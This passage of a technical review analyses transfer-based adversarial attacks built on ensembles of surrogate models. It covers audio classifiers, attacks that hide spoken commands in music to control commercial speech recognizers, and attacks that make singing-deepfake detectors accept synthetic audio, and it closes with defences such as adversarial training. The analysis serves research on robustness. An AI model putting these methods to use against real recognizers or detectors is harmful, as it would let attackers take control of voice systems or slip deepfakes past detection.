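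This makes the idea of overfitting to a surrogate precise. The same argument limits the difference between a model's training error and its error on new data, except that here models take the place of training examples. An attack on one surrogate is then like training on a single example. One difference is that statisticians usually assume independent examples, whereas surrogates tend to find the same inputs easy because they learned similar tasks. Yao and colleagues therefore rely on a recent mathematical result that allows for dependence. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is a small probability here, not the perturbation),

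TE ≤ 4R + β · √( (18γ/N) · ln( 2^(2 + 1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ ) )

where β is the largest possible loss, α can be any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). The other two quantities describe the surrogates:

- R measures their complexity relative to the available inputs. To define it, mark each surrogate +1 or −1 at random, then look for an input with a high loss on the surrogates marked +1 and a low loss on the others. If such inputs are easy to find, an attack can fit the peculiarities of particular surrogates. For simple fully connected networks, the paper's limit on R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and also shrinks when the weights are smaller.
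- H, called the Hellinger integral, measures how much the surrogates depend on one another. It equals 1 if they are independent and is larger otherwise.

The bound therefore gets tighter with more surrogates, less dependence between them and less complexity, but it is still far too loose to predict a transfer rate. With independent surrogates, α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about β · √(170/N), or 6.5β for four surrogates. The transferability error cannot exceed β, so the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than 171 surrogates, and dependence raises that number.

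A second bound in the paper contains a term for dependence that isn't divided by N, so adding surrogates doesn't average it away. The shared part b behaved similarly in the illustration.

The evidence for choosing less complex surrogates is mixed. When Yao and colleagues capped the size of the weights in six small networks, the networks' average accuracy under attack was 92.1% with the tightest cap, 77.9% with a moderate one and 80.5% with the loosest, so the attack was strongest at intermediate complexity. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, weaker regularization made attacks more successful, which contradicts the advice to choose less complex surrogates.

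Fine-tuning three ImageNet surrogates with a loss that encourages sparse outputs reduced the overall size of their weights by 1% to 21%. The average success rate on five held-out networks rose from 60.1% to 61.9% with the momentum attack, and by similar amounts with two other attacks. The comparison was with the original surrogates, so the extra training alone may explain some of the small gain.

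### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao and colleagues also split the average loss into two parts. For a task with the labels +1 and −1 and a squared-error loss,

average loss = (average output − label)² + variance of the outputs

They call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. Suppose the correct label is 1, and three models give an altered recording the outputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The average output is 0, so the vulnerability is 1. The diversity, which is the variance of the outputs, is 0.167, so the total is 1.167. This matches the average of the three models' losses, 2.25, 1 and 0.25.

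A higher average loss means a smaller transferability error, so attackers are advised to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The formula doesn't fully support this advice, because the variance that reduces the transferability error is taken across the whole distribution of models, which the attacker doesn't choose. The same split into average loss and variance works for a set of surrogates, but there it describes L_E, which can be high because the perturbation has overfitted to those surrogates.

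More diversity can also raise the average loss while fooling fewer models. If three models all output −0.2 for a recording whose label is 1, the average loss is 1.44, and all three are wrong. If they output −1.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the average output is still −0.2 but the average loss rises to 2.16, even though only one model is wrong.

The paper extends the split to tasks with many labels, replacing the average output with the normalized geometric mean of the models' probabilities. For softmax outputs, this is the same as averaging their logits. Two common ways of attacking an ensemble therefore differ by exactly the diversity term:

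average of the losses = loss of the averaged logits + disagreement

For the toy surrogates A and B, which preferred "cello" to "clarinet" by one and five points, the average loss is 0.160, of which 0.049 is the loss on the averaged logits and 0.111 is the disagreement. An attack on averaged losses can raise its objective by increasing the disagreement, but an attack on averaged logits can't. Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits transferred better than averaging losses to all four held-out networks, so encouraging disagreement evidently didn't help there. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, though, because the two methods also give the surrogates different amounts of influence.

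To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small image networks, one for each combination of six designs (three fully connected and three convolutional), three ways of altering the training images, and three strengths of regularization. They used the momentum attack on up to 18 of these networks together and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a separately trained ResNet-18. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and CIFAR-10.

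On all three datasets, success against ResNet-18 rose with the number of surrogates. But the variance of the outputs was only about a tenth of the loss in tests that followed the attack over 20 steps. As the ensemble grew on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability, and it sometimes fell while success continued to rise. Diversity in this sense therefore explains very little of the improvement. Nearly all of the improvement appears in the vulnerability term, which shows that the attack became stronger but not why.

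The order of the surrogates further complicates the result. The fully connected networks joined the ensemble first and the convolutional ones later. Since the target, ResNet-18, is convolutional, enlarging the ensemble also made it more like the target, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of similarity.

### When the target is not part of the sample

The sampling theory suits a target that differs from the surrogates only by chance, such as the 100 digit classifiers that Katzir and Elovici trained from different starting weights. It fits less well when an attacker uses several log-mel classifiers to attack a waveform model.

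Suppose half of the possible targets take log-mel spectrograms and half take raw audio, and a perturbation produces an average loss of 3 on the first half and 0.5 on the second. The average loss over all targets, L_P, is then 1.75. If all the surrogates take log-mel spectrograms, their average loss, L_E, approaches 3 as their number grows, so the gap between L_E and L_P approaches 1.25 rather than zero.

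Yao and colleagues extend their theorem to surrogates and targets from different distributions by defining a wider distribution that contains both, such as all models with low error. The proof still works, but only if the surrogates are sampled from this wider distribution. An attacker who uses whatever models are available does not meet this condition.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, reject the assumption. They give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer target, which may learn from the same pictures but differ substantially in architecture and training. Their own bound limits how badly an attack can do on the targets, using three quantities:

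- how badly it does on the surrogates
- how sharply the loss changes around the perturbed input
- how much the distributions of surrogates and targets differ in ways that affect the attack

Adding surrogates of the same kind can't remove the last of these. Zheng, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier attacks usually control only one or two of the three. Their attack, DRAP, uses surrogates with varied weaknesses and looks for perturbed inputs around which the loss is flat. They report that it outperformed 23 other attacks and that the varied surrogates and the flat loss both contributed.

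The attacker can't calculate the difference between the surrogates and an unseen target, so using varied surrogates is only a substitute for knowing it. Varied surrogates reduce the difference if some of them resemble the target.

### Similar to the target, different from one another

A surrogate helps if its gradient resembles the target's, but it adds little if its gradient also resembles those of the other surrogates. For gradients scaled to length 1, the cosine between their average and the target's gradient is exactly

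c̄ / √( (1 + (N − 1) · ρ) / N )

where c̄ is the average cosine between a surrogate and the target, and ρ is the average cosine between two surrogates. The earlier illustration is a special case, with c̄ = a and ρ = a + b. The table gives invented examples with four surrogates each.

| The four surrogates | c̄ | ρ | Cosine of their average with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| near copies of one network | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.054 |
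| equally close to the target, but varied | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.093 |
| less close to the target, but varied | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| unlike one another and almost unlike the target | 0.01 | 0 | 0.020 |

Varied surrogates can therefore outperform near copies of a better surrogate. But adding a surrogate can make the attack worse. For example, adding a fifth model to the ensemble in the second row would lower the cosine from 0.093 to 0.085 if the new model's gradient were at right angles to the target's and to those of the other four.

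In audio, the input representation affects both ρ and c̄. Surrogates that take log-mel spectrograms are all insensitive to many changes in phase, which should raise ρ. Adding a surrogate that takes raw audio would probably lower ρ. If the target also takes raw audio, c̄ should rise. If the target takes log-mel spectrograms, c̄ may fall, and the extra surrogate could help or hurt.

*TRS* (2021) gives theoretical support for choosing surrogates that resemble the target. It proves a lower and an upper bound on the probability of transfer, and both rise with the similarity between the two models' gradients. The lower bound is roughly

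C − k · √(1 − S)

Here S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs, and C and k are positive and depend on the models and the attack. Since S is a worst case, the bound is probably too loose to predict real transfer rates. The paper's theorems show that lower gradient similarity reduces transfer, although Yao and colleagues cite it as showing the reverse. *TRS* uses low similarity as a defence, training the members of an ensemble to have different gradients so that a single perturbation is less likely to fool them all.

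Dissimilar gradients at the clean input don't guarantee this, because gradients can change direction within the perturbation budget. An attacker can therefore rely on gradient cosines measured on clean recordings only for the first steps of an attack. The theorems link transfer more tightly to gradient similarity when both models are smooth. In one test on handwritten digits, an ensemble trained with only a penalty on gradient similarity had 0% accuracy under a direct 50-step attack, while one trained with the full method, which also enforces smoothness, had 93%. Smoothness also makes each model harder to fool on its own, so reduced transfer may account for only part of the improvement.

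*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) also links transfer to the similarity between surrogate and target, and proves for linear models that transfer depends directly on this similarity. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform almost equally well on the same task. In an experiment, researchers attacked the best model in such a set and then looked for the member that performed best on the perturbed data. The stronger the attack, the less this member resembled the attacked model.

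*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes choosing surrogates only for how much they differ from one another. The method starts with the two object detectors whose gradients are least similar, then adds dissimilar candidates one at a time. This keeps ρ low but doesn't account for c̄. The method would choose a detector with unusual gradients early, even though those gradients might not resemble the target's either.

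### The dispute over diversity

Yao and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether diversity helps. Some researchers, including those who developed ghost networks, recommend attacking more varied models. Other methods reduce variation: SVRE reduces the variance between the surrogates' gradients, and AdaEA blocks changes to pixels where the gradients disagree. Yao and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which some methods favour diversity and others vulnerability.

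The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because SVRE and AdaEA's filter change how the attack uses the surrogates' gradients, not how alike the surrogates are. They make the attack depend less on any one model, which can work with a varied ensemble too. An attacker can choose very different surrogates and still search for a perturbation that works on all of them.

Papers also use "diversity" for different quantities. Yao and colleagues measure variance in the models' outputs, while *TRS* measures cosines between gradients. Two surrogates with parallel gradients could still have considerably different outputs, but the second would give the attack no new direction. Yao and colleagues expect large differences in outputs to go with differences in gradients, but leave this for future work.

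In experiments on images, adversarial examples mostly transfer better when the surrogates differ substantially. Wang and colleagues found that ensembles made from variants of one network, such as ghost networks, tended to do worse than other ensembles, which they attribute largely to limited diversity. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing one especially good surrogate with several LGV variants of it can reduce transfer. The extra training that produces the variants may undo some of what made the original a good surrogate.

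*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) helps separate the effect of variety among surrogates from the effect of their number. Average success rates rose as the number of surrogate networks increased from four to six and then eight. One of the attacks, CSA, used several saved checkpoints of each network but always 28 in total, so its success rate rose without an increase in the number of models attacked. Some of the added networks may have been closer to the targets, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

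Reducing the variance of the gradients, as SVRE does, doesn't always help. In the ImageNet test by Yao and colleagues, the original surrogates were two convolutional networks and Visformer, a transformer adapted for images. SVRE averaged 58.0% on the five held-out networks, compared with 60.1% for the plain momentum attack. Xiong and colleagues found a large gain from SVRE with four convolutional networks, so its benefit may depend on the ensemble.

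### Flat regions of the loss

Another explanation for the success of ensembles is that they steer the attack toward perturbed inputs around which the loss is flat. Suppose the target's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. A perturbation at the top of a narrow peak in the surrogate's loss may then miss the target's peak, while one on a broad plateau will still work. Near the top, a shift of s lowers the loss by about

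½ · h · s²

where h is the curvature. Imagine a peak with a height of 5 and a curvature of 200, and a plateau with a height of 4 and a curvature of 10. With a shift of 0.2, the target's loss is 1 at the point where the surrogate has its peak and 3.8 where it has its plateau. The plateau is the better choice, although the peak is higher on the surrogate.

Averaging losses across surrogates makes it easier to avoid narrow peaks. Suppose one of four surrogates has a peak loss of 5 at a point where the others have a loss near zero. The average loss at that point is about 1.25, compared with 4 on a plateau where all four surrogates have a loss of 4.

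The success of CWA and LGV fits this explanation, but the theory is incomplete. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both report that flatness improved transfer in experiments and acknowledge that they lack a theoretical explanation. The bound from Zheng, Wu and colleagues provides part of one. In that bound, flatness helps an attack transfer from the available surrogates to other models of the same kind. The difference between surrogates and targets is a separate term, so a perturbation can lie in a flat region for every log-mel classifier and still fail on a waveform model.

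Flatness isn't enough, because clean recordings often lie in flat regions too. Surrogate B gave the correct class a probability of 99.3% for the unaltered cello recording, so its loss was 0.007 and had almost no slope. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that an attack also has to keep the loss high, and that it is difficult to achieve both high loss and flatness. In a 2024 analysis that Yao and colleagues cite, Fan and colleagues separate an attack's effect near the perturbed input from the change in loss between models, and they also find that flatness doesn't fully determine transfer.

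Researchers also disagree about what kind of flatness matters. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes zeroth-order flatness, where the loss changes little nearby, from first-order flatness, where its gradient stays small nearby. The paper's attack, AFA, searches for both. It had higher success rates than the other gradient-based attacks in tests that averaged the logits of two surrogates, covering all six pairs from a set of four networks. It also did better against adversarially trained targets. These tests compare complete attacks, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from flatness rather than from better alignment with the targets' gradients.

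An experiment on audio classifiers could compare the two explanations. Researchers would compute perturbations on ensembles of different sizes at the same SNR, then measure each perturbation's cosine similarity to the held-out target's gradient and the curvature of the surrogates' loss around the perturbed sound. If averaging the gradients is the main cause, cosine similarity should predict most of the gain in transfer. If flatness matters separately, perturbations with equal cosine similarity should transfer better where the surrogates' loss is flatter.

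## What ensembles add in audio experiments

Audio experiments only partly test the theories of ensemble attacks. The most detailed results come from Tian and colleagues, who attacked a waveform model and a spectrogram model together and then added two more surrogates. Other teams have combined speech recognizers or speech encoders, but they usually changed the attack along with the surrogates, which makes it harder to tell what the extra models contributed.

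### One waveform and one spectrogram surrogate

Tian and colleagues took one-second clips from UrbanSound8K and from ShipsEar, a collection of underwater ship recordings. They used only clips that every model classified correctly. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.01.

The six waveform models were a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet, a DenseNet, a recurrent network and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The six spectrogram models were a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, a ShuffleNet, a DenseNet, a transformer and an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

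With a single surrogate, the momentum attack transferred poorly between waveform and spectrogram inputs. On UrbanSound8K, perturbations made on a waveform model succeeded 96.0% of the time on waveform input and 19.0% on spectrogram input. Perturbations made on a spectrogram model succeeded 88.6% of the time on spectrogram input and 23.7% on waveform input. These figures are probably success rates on the two ordinary ResNet-18s, although Tian and colleagues label them as averages. The same chart's figures for the two-surrogate attack exactly match the individual results for those two networks. If so, sharing the ResNet-18 design did little to make up for the difference in input.

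Attacking both ResNet-18s at once, with equally weighted logits, had a success rate of 96.1% on the waveform network and 73.8% on the spectrogram network. The spectrogram rate was up from 19.0%, but the increase isn't transfer, because the spectrogram network was now a surrogate. Attacking that network alone had reached 88.6%, so adding the waveform network lowered the rate. The rate on the waveform network did not fall in the joint attack, so that network evidently dominated it. This can happen when one model's logits are steeper than the other's, as in the earlier example with two samples.

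### How the adaptive weights work

To correct the imbalance, Tian and colleagues adjust the weights at every step. They combine the logits of the waveform model, l_w, and the spectrogram model, l_s, as

η · l_w + (1 − η) · l_s

where η is the waveform model's share. Each step then has five parts:

1. The attack sets η to 0.5.
2. It takes a trial step along each surrogate's own gradient and records that surrogate's probabilities, p_w or p_s.
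3. It takes another trial step from the same starting point, along the gradient of the combined loss, and records the probabilities p given by the combined logits.
4. It computes the cosine similarities c_w = cos(p_w, p) and c_s = cos(p_s, p).
5. It sets a new η and takes the real step with it:

η = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ρ − 1))), where ρ = c_s / c_w

If the combined output is closer to the waveform model's result than to the spectrogram model's, the waveform model is dominating. Then ρ is below 1, η falls below 0.5, and the spectrogram model gets more weight.

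Suppose the only labels are "cello" and "clarinet". After their own trial steps, the waveform model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%, and the spectrogram model gives 60% and 40%. The combined step gives 30% and 70%. The cosines are 0.99 for the waveform model and 0.84 for the spectrogram model, so ρ is 0.85. With k = 3, the waveform model's weight falls to 39% and the spectrogram model's rises to 61%.

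The constant k controls how strongly the weights respond. Tian and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and kept 3 because it gave the highest average success rate. If they measured that rate on the same models they report results for, the results slightly overstate the method's success.

They compare outputs because the cosine between two audio gradients tends to be close to zero, which they consider too uninformative to guide the weights. With two surrogates, the trial steps increase the number of gradient computations per step to six, compared with two for equal weights.

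### The gain on held-out models

Adaptive weighting raised the published average on spectrogram models from 41.8% to 47.7% with the momentum attack. That average includes the surrogate, whose own result rose from 73.8% to 89.8%. The averages below are calculated from the individual results and cover only the five held-out models of each kind.

| Attack used at each step | Waveform, equal weights | Waveform, adaptive | Spectrogram, equal weights | Spectrogram, adaptive |
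|---|---|---|---|---|
| momentum | 36.0% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 39.3% |
| Nesterov momentum | 36.5% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 41.3% |
| variance tuning | 36.5% | 39.8% | 36.3% | 43.2% |
| enhanced momentum | 38.2% | 40.1% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

The last three attacks refine the momentum attack. Variance tuning and enhanced momentum, for example, also use gradients from points near the current sound.

Adaptive weighting raised the success rate in all eight comparisons, by between half a percentage point and seven points. With the basic momentum attack, the average gain on the five held-out spectrogram models was 3.9 points, not the published 5.9. Most of that gain came from the spectrogram ResNet-50, a deeper version of the ResNet-18 surrogate, where success rose from 56.4% to 68.9%. Average success on the other four models rose only from 30.1% to 31.9%. Giving the spectrogram ResNet-18 more influence therefore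 mainly helped against the similar ResNet-50.

The gain was more even with variance tuning, where every held-out spectrogram model became easier to fool by at least 2.5 points. (The published average for adaptive weights in that test, 49.7%, doesn't match the six results behind it, which average 51.2%.)

All of these attacks had low success rates, between 4.9% and 8.8%, against the adversarially trained ResNet-18s. These models have the same architecture as the surrogates, so sharing one doesn't guarantee transfer when the training differs. Awad and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on ordinary image surrogates also transfer less well to adversarially trained targets, though the difference was much smaller.

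In another test, Tian and colleagues used the transformer as a surrogate in place of the spectrogram ResNet-18. They report that adaptive weighting again beat equal weighting on both UrbanSound8K and ShipsEar, but they show these results only in charts. All the attacks had the same ε, but some of the gains could still come from louder noise, because they don't report the SNR of any perturbation.

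### Number against resemblance

Tian and colleagues then attacked four models, adding the waveform DenseNet and the spectrogram transformer to the two ResNet-18s. In the adaptive version, they averaged the waveform models and the spectrogram models separately, then applied the adaptive weights between the two groups. Three waveform models (ResNet-50, EfficientNet and the recurrent network) and three spectrogram models (ResNet-50, ShuffleNet and DenseNet) were held out with both two and four surrogates, so results on these six can be compared fairly.

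Doubling the number of surrogates made almost no difference when the momentum attack used equal weights. The average success rate rose from 44.8% to 45.2% on the three waveform models and from 47.8% to 48.8% on the three spectrogram models. With 1,000 clips, a single success rate near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so either change could be due to chance. With adaptive weights, the average rose from 45.1% to 46.9% on the waveform models and from 53.7% to 57.7% on the spectrogram models.

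Another test removed the spectrogram ResNet-18 from the four-model ensemble. The table shows what happened to the held-out spectrogram models.

| Surrogates | Weights | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNet | DenseNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two ResNet-18s, one of each kind | equal | 56.4% | 42.5% | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| the same two, plus waveform DenseNet and spectrogram transformer | equal | 56.9% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 48.8% |
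| the same four, without the spectrogram ResNet-18 | equal | 23.2% | 37.2% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| two ResNet-18s, one of each kind | adaptive | 68.9% | 45.5% | 46.8% | 53.7% |
| the same two, plus waveform DenseNet and spectrogram transformer | adaptive | 69.9% | 48.1% | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| the same four, without the spectrogram ResNet-18 | adaptive | 39.2% | 48.0% | 46.9% | 44.7% |

With adaptive weights, removing this surrogate cut success on ResNet-50 from 69.9% to 39.2%. Success fell by eight points on DenseNet and hardly changed on ShuffleNet. The drop was largest on the target that most resembled the removed surrogate. If only the number of surrogates mattered, going from four to three should have affected the targets more evenly.

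The two-model ensemble beat the three-model one by nine points on average, entirely because of ResNet-50. The three-model ensemble was slightly better on ShuffleNet and DenseNet. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't tell in advance which ensemble to use. This is a practical reason to include several designs, since each extra model raises the chance that at least one surrogate is close to the target.

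A shared architecture may matter less when the surrogate and target take different input types. With adaptive weights, the four-model ensemble, which included a waveform DenseNet, did 8.4 points better on the spectrogram DenseNet than the two-model ensemble. This advantage disappeared without the spectrogram ResNet-18, even though the waveform DenseNet remained, so it seems to have come from combining several surrogates rather than from the two DenseNets' shared design.

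Removing the spectrogram ResNet-18 also made it a held-out target, so its results can be used to estimate how much an ensemble adds to a single surrogate. If the chart describes the ResNet-18s, perturbations made on the waveform ResNet-18 alone fooled the spectrogram ResNet-18 19.0% of the time. Adding the waveform DenseNet and the spectrogram transformer as surrogates raised this to 30.7% with equal weights and 50.7% with adaptive weights. At least one of the surrogates then took spectrograms, as the target does, so the gain may come more from including the target's input type than from using three models.

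Adaptive weights may outperform equal weights partly because they start by giving waveform and spectrogram models half the weight each. With two waveform models and one spectrogram model, equal weights give the spectrogram model only a third. The success rate on the transformer, a surrogate in both attacks, was 64.4% with equal weights and 96.7% with adaptive ones. Fixed weights that give each kind of model half might recover some of the difference without any trial steps.

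Tian and colleagues also tested three ensemble methods developed for images on the same four surrogates. All three did better than equal weights on the held-out spectrogram models, with averages from 52.4% to 56.5%. CWA did best, about one percentage point below adaptive weighting, but it reached only 41.8% on the held-out waveform models, compared with 45.2% for equal weights. In this experiment, how the attack combined four surrogates mattered more than using four instead of two.

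### Ensembles of speech recognizers

Making a speech recognizer output a chosen command is harder than making a classifier give a wrong label, so an ensemble has more room to help. Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the transferable audio adversarial attack via ensemble methods*, combined three recognizers, DeepSpeech, Kaldi's ASpIRE model and Lingvo, to hide spoken commands in four-second clips of music. They tested two ways of using the gradients:

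- The random version picks one recognizer at each step and follows its gradient.
- The weighted version adds the three gradients together, giving less weight to longer ones so that no recognizer dominates.

The weight of recognizer i is

wᵢ = exp(−‖gᵢ‖) / Σⱼ exp(−‖gⱼ‖)

For audio, this formula is very sensitive to small differences in gradient length. Before weighting, the attack divides each gradient by the average absolute value of its entries. If the entries follow a bell curve, the gradient of a four-second clip at 16 kHz then has a length of about 317. A gradient only 1% shorter is about 3 units shorter and gets 24 times the weight. If the code follows the printed formula, the weighted version may therefore rely almost entirely on one recognizer at each step.

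On three commercially hosted recognizers, the random version produced the chosen command 69% of the time and the weighted version 59%. Guo and colleagues conclude that random selection works better, possibly because it prevents overfitting to any one model. But the random version's perturbations were also much louder, with an average SNR of 13.3 dB compared with 17.7 dB for the weighted version.

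The sample was also small. The published article describes 50 examples, but an earlier version of the paper by Guo and colleagues describes 20 and gives the same averages. In the earlier version, the random method succeeded in 41 of 60 tests and the weighted method in 35. That difference of six could easily be luck, and the weighted method did better on one of the three recognizers.

The same version allows a rough comparison with attacks on one surrogate. CommanderSong, computed on Kaldi alone, succeeded in 14 of 60 tests on the same hosted recognizers, with an SNR of 19.0 dB. The weighted ensemble succeeded in 35 at a similar SNR, but it also used momentum, dropout and random noise. Guo and colleagues found that adding noise helped a single-surrogate attack transfer, up to a point, so the two extra surrogates may account for only part of the difference.

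Guo and colleagues apply dropout to the sound, setting a random share p of the audio samples to zero before each gradient computation, whereas ghost networks apply it to the surrogate's units. Transfer was highest at p = 0.5 for both versions of the ensemble, then declined, and reached zero at p = 1, where no sound is left. They interpret a higher p as a larger number of models, although every masked clip passes through the same three recognizers. Masking may instead help by preventing the perturbation from relying on a few samples, which would reduce overfitting without adding models.

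Guo and colleagues became interested in dropout after using it in an attack on Kaldi alone. They submitted the adversarial audio to hosted recognizers after every ten steps, and after about 80 queries the recognizers output the chosen command. The attack computed its gradients only on Kaldi, but they used the hosted recognizers' outputs to tell when a version worked, so this was not pure transfer. They did not vary the number of surrogates, because they found few suitable recognizers with public code.

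*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports stronger results without any queries. Its attack, ZQ-Attack, uses surrogates chosen to cover different types of recognizer and optimizes the perturbation on one surrogate after another, drawing on information from the others at each stage. The paper reports 100% success on both four hosted recognizers, at an average SNR of 21.9 dB, and 16 open-source recognizers, at 19.7 dB. These perturbations were considerably quieter than those of Guo and colleagues.

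Part of ZQ-Attack's success may come from its starting point, which is a quiet recording of the command rather than silence or random noise. Because the perturbation already contains real speech, optimizing it against the surrogates only has to make it strong enough for a recognizer to transcribe. Chen and colleagues found that perturbations resembling an ordinary pronunciation can transfer from a single recognizer. The overall success rate doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from this starting point and how much from using several types of surrogate.

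### Pairs of speech encoders

*Escaping the Linearity Trap* compared combinations of surrogates for attacking singing-deepfake detectors. Each detector combines a self-supervised encoder with a smaller network that decides whether the singing is real or synthetic. The surrogates had the same general structure but simpler decision networks, and were trained on a separate part of the same singing collection. The attack was designed to make detectors accept synthetic singing as real, with ε = 0.01.

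When both surrogates used WavLM encoders, one small and one large, the attack succeeded only 57.1% of the time on a detector built on XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. The best pair combined the large WavLM with the small wav2vec 2.0. Both encoders learned from unlabelled speech, but wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick out the correct representation of a hidden stretch of sound from several candidates, while WavLM learns to predict a category for it. The paper attributes the pair's success to these complementary objectives.

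In the main experiments, this pair succeeded on 81% to 93% of the synthetic recordings that XLS-R detectors had identified correctly, depending on the rest of the detector. But wav2vec 2.0 is the surrogate most closely related to XLS-R, so replacing one WavLM with it made the ensemble both more varied and closer to the target. This comparison can't separate the two effects. Tian and colleagues saw a similar change on ResNet-50 when they added a ResNet-18 to the ensemble.

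Adversarial examples made with the small WavLM and XLS-R together transferred poorly, even though these two models also had different training objectives. The paper suggests that an encoder trained on English and one trained on many languages pull the perturbation in conflicting directions, and it recommends surrogates that work on similar material but extract features differently. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which varied surrogates help only if each still resembles the target. But the paper shows most of these results only in a chart, and only one conflicting pair supports its explanation.

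Adding a third encoder to the best pair gave the highest success rate, but by a negligible margin. The paper concludes that the pair already covers most of the directions that matter. The gain may have been so small partly because the target detectors' eight encoders came from only four families (wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, HuBERT and UniSpeech), two of which were already represented in the pair. A third surrogate might have helped more against detectors based on less familiar encoders.

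This attack also uses its two surrogates for different purposes rather than averaging them. It first uses wav2vec 2.0 to move the sound away from its original representation, then WavLM to make it look less synthetic. A third model has no obvious role here, so the result may not apply to attacks that average losses or logits.

The attack method mattered a great deal, as it did in the experiments of Tian and colleagues. With the same access to surrogates, the basic iterative attack averaged 49% over 24 combinations of encoder and decision network, while the paper's method averaged 89%.

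### Comparison with larger image ensembles

None of these audio ensembles contained more than a handful of models, while image researchers have tested much larger ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the one that introduced ensemble attacks, used between 1 and 64 surrogates. They chose the surrogates at random from a pool of 64 image classifiers with many architectures. The attacks were targeted, and the held-out targets included Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The attack success rate rose roughly as

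success rate = a · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and a and C are constants fitted to the results.

Under this rule, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 therefore helps as much as going from one to two, but takes 32 more models instead of one. The reported overall improvement on ordinary image classifiers is more than 30%. If this means 30 percentage points over the six doublings from 1 to 64, each doubling adds about five.

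In the audio experiment, doubling the surrogates from two to four added 0.4 and 1.0 points with equal weights, and 1.8 and 4.0 points with adaptive weights. Only the 4.0-point gain is close to the gain per doubling for images. But Tian and colleagues tested just one ensemble of each size, and *Scaling Laws* found that success varied widely between small ensembles, depending on which models they contained. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of the average effect of doubling in audio.

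The image attack also didn't use plain averaging. The team combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequency content, after finding that the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled out in a simple momentum attack as the ensemble grew towards 30 models. The average gradient shrank towards zero, which the team argues can stop the attack from making progress.

A shorter average gradient isn't always worse, because the momentum attack divides the gradient by its size and then keeps only the signs. In the earlier illustration with a = 0.05 and b = 0, the average of 30 gradients has 29% of their original length, but its alignment with the target keeps rising as more gradients are added. Cancellation becomes harmful when the surrogates share so little that the signs of the average are mostly accidental. These experiments don't show whether audio gradients reach that point with 30 models,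 but the near-zero cosines between them make it a reasonable concern.

Resemblance between the surrogates and the target may also explain part of the image result. In one test in *Scaling Laws*, attacks succeeded 77% to 79% of the time on ResNeXt-50, which is closely related to the ResNets in the pool, and 58% to 65% of the time on Swin and ConvNeXt. A larger random draw from a varied pool is more likely to include a model closely related to the target, so success could rise with the number of surrogates even if most of them contribute little to the attack on any particular target.

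*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) suggests that an attack can benefit from more image models without using all of them at every step. An ordinary ensemble of four surrogates averaged 45.2% over eight targets, some of them defended, while a smaller ensemble, apparently three of the four, averaged 40.6%. The paper's selective method also reached 45.2%, but it used no more memory than the smaller ensemble and took nearly the same time. With apparently two models per step, it used even less memory and reached 44.4%. The variety of models over the whole attack may therefore matter more than the number used at once.

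An audio version of the scaling experiment would need many classifiers of both input types, several random ensembles of each size and a fixed SNR. Researchers could then compare ensembles of equal size with and without a model closely related to the target, to measure how much of the gain remains without one.

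## What reduces transfer

A perturbation fails to transfer if it barely affects the unseen model or is damaged before reaching it. Developers can retrain the model to make it less sensitive to perturbations. Compression, background noise and echo can damage the perturbation, even when they aren't intended as a defence.

Any of these defences can look better than it is if it is tested without an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. Such tests only show how well the defence works against attackers who don't know it is there.

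### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on clean recordings. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after the worst permitted perturbation:

minimize over the weights: the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with every sample of δ between −ε and ε

Each step of adversarial training runs a short attack on the current model, then trains the model to label the perturbed audio correctly. Over a short distance, the worst perturbation raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, so this training shrinks the gradient. The effect of a transferred perturbation is proportional to the size of the target's gradient, so a smaller gradient should weaken the perturbation whichever surrogate it came from.

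This fits the audio results of Tian and colleagues, whose attacks fooled adversarially trained ResNet-18s only 4.9% to 8.8% of the time. But all their surrogates were ordinarily trained, so the attacks were not adapted to the defense. In image experiments, adversarially trained surrogates worked far better against adversarially trained targets.

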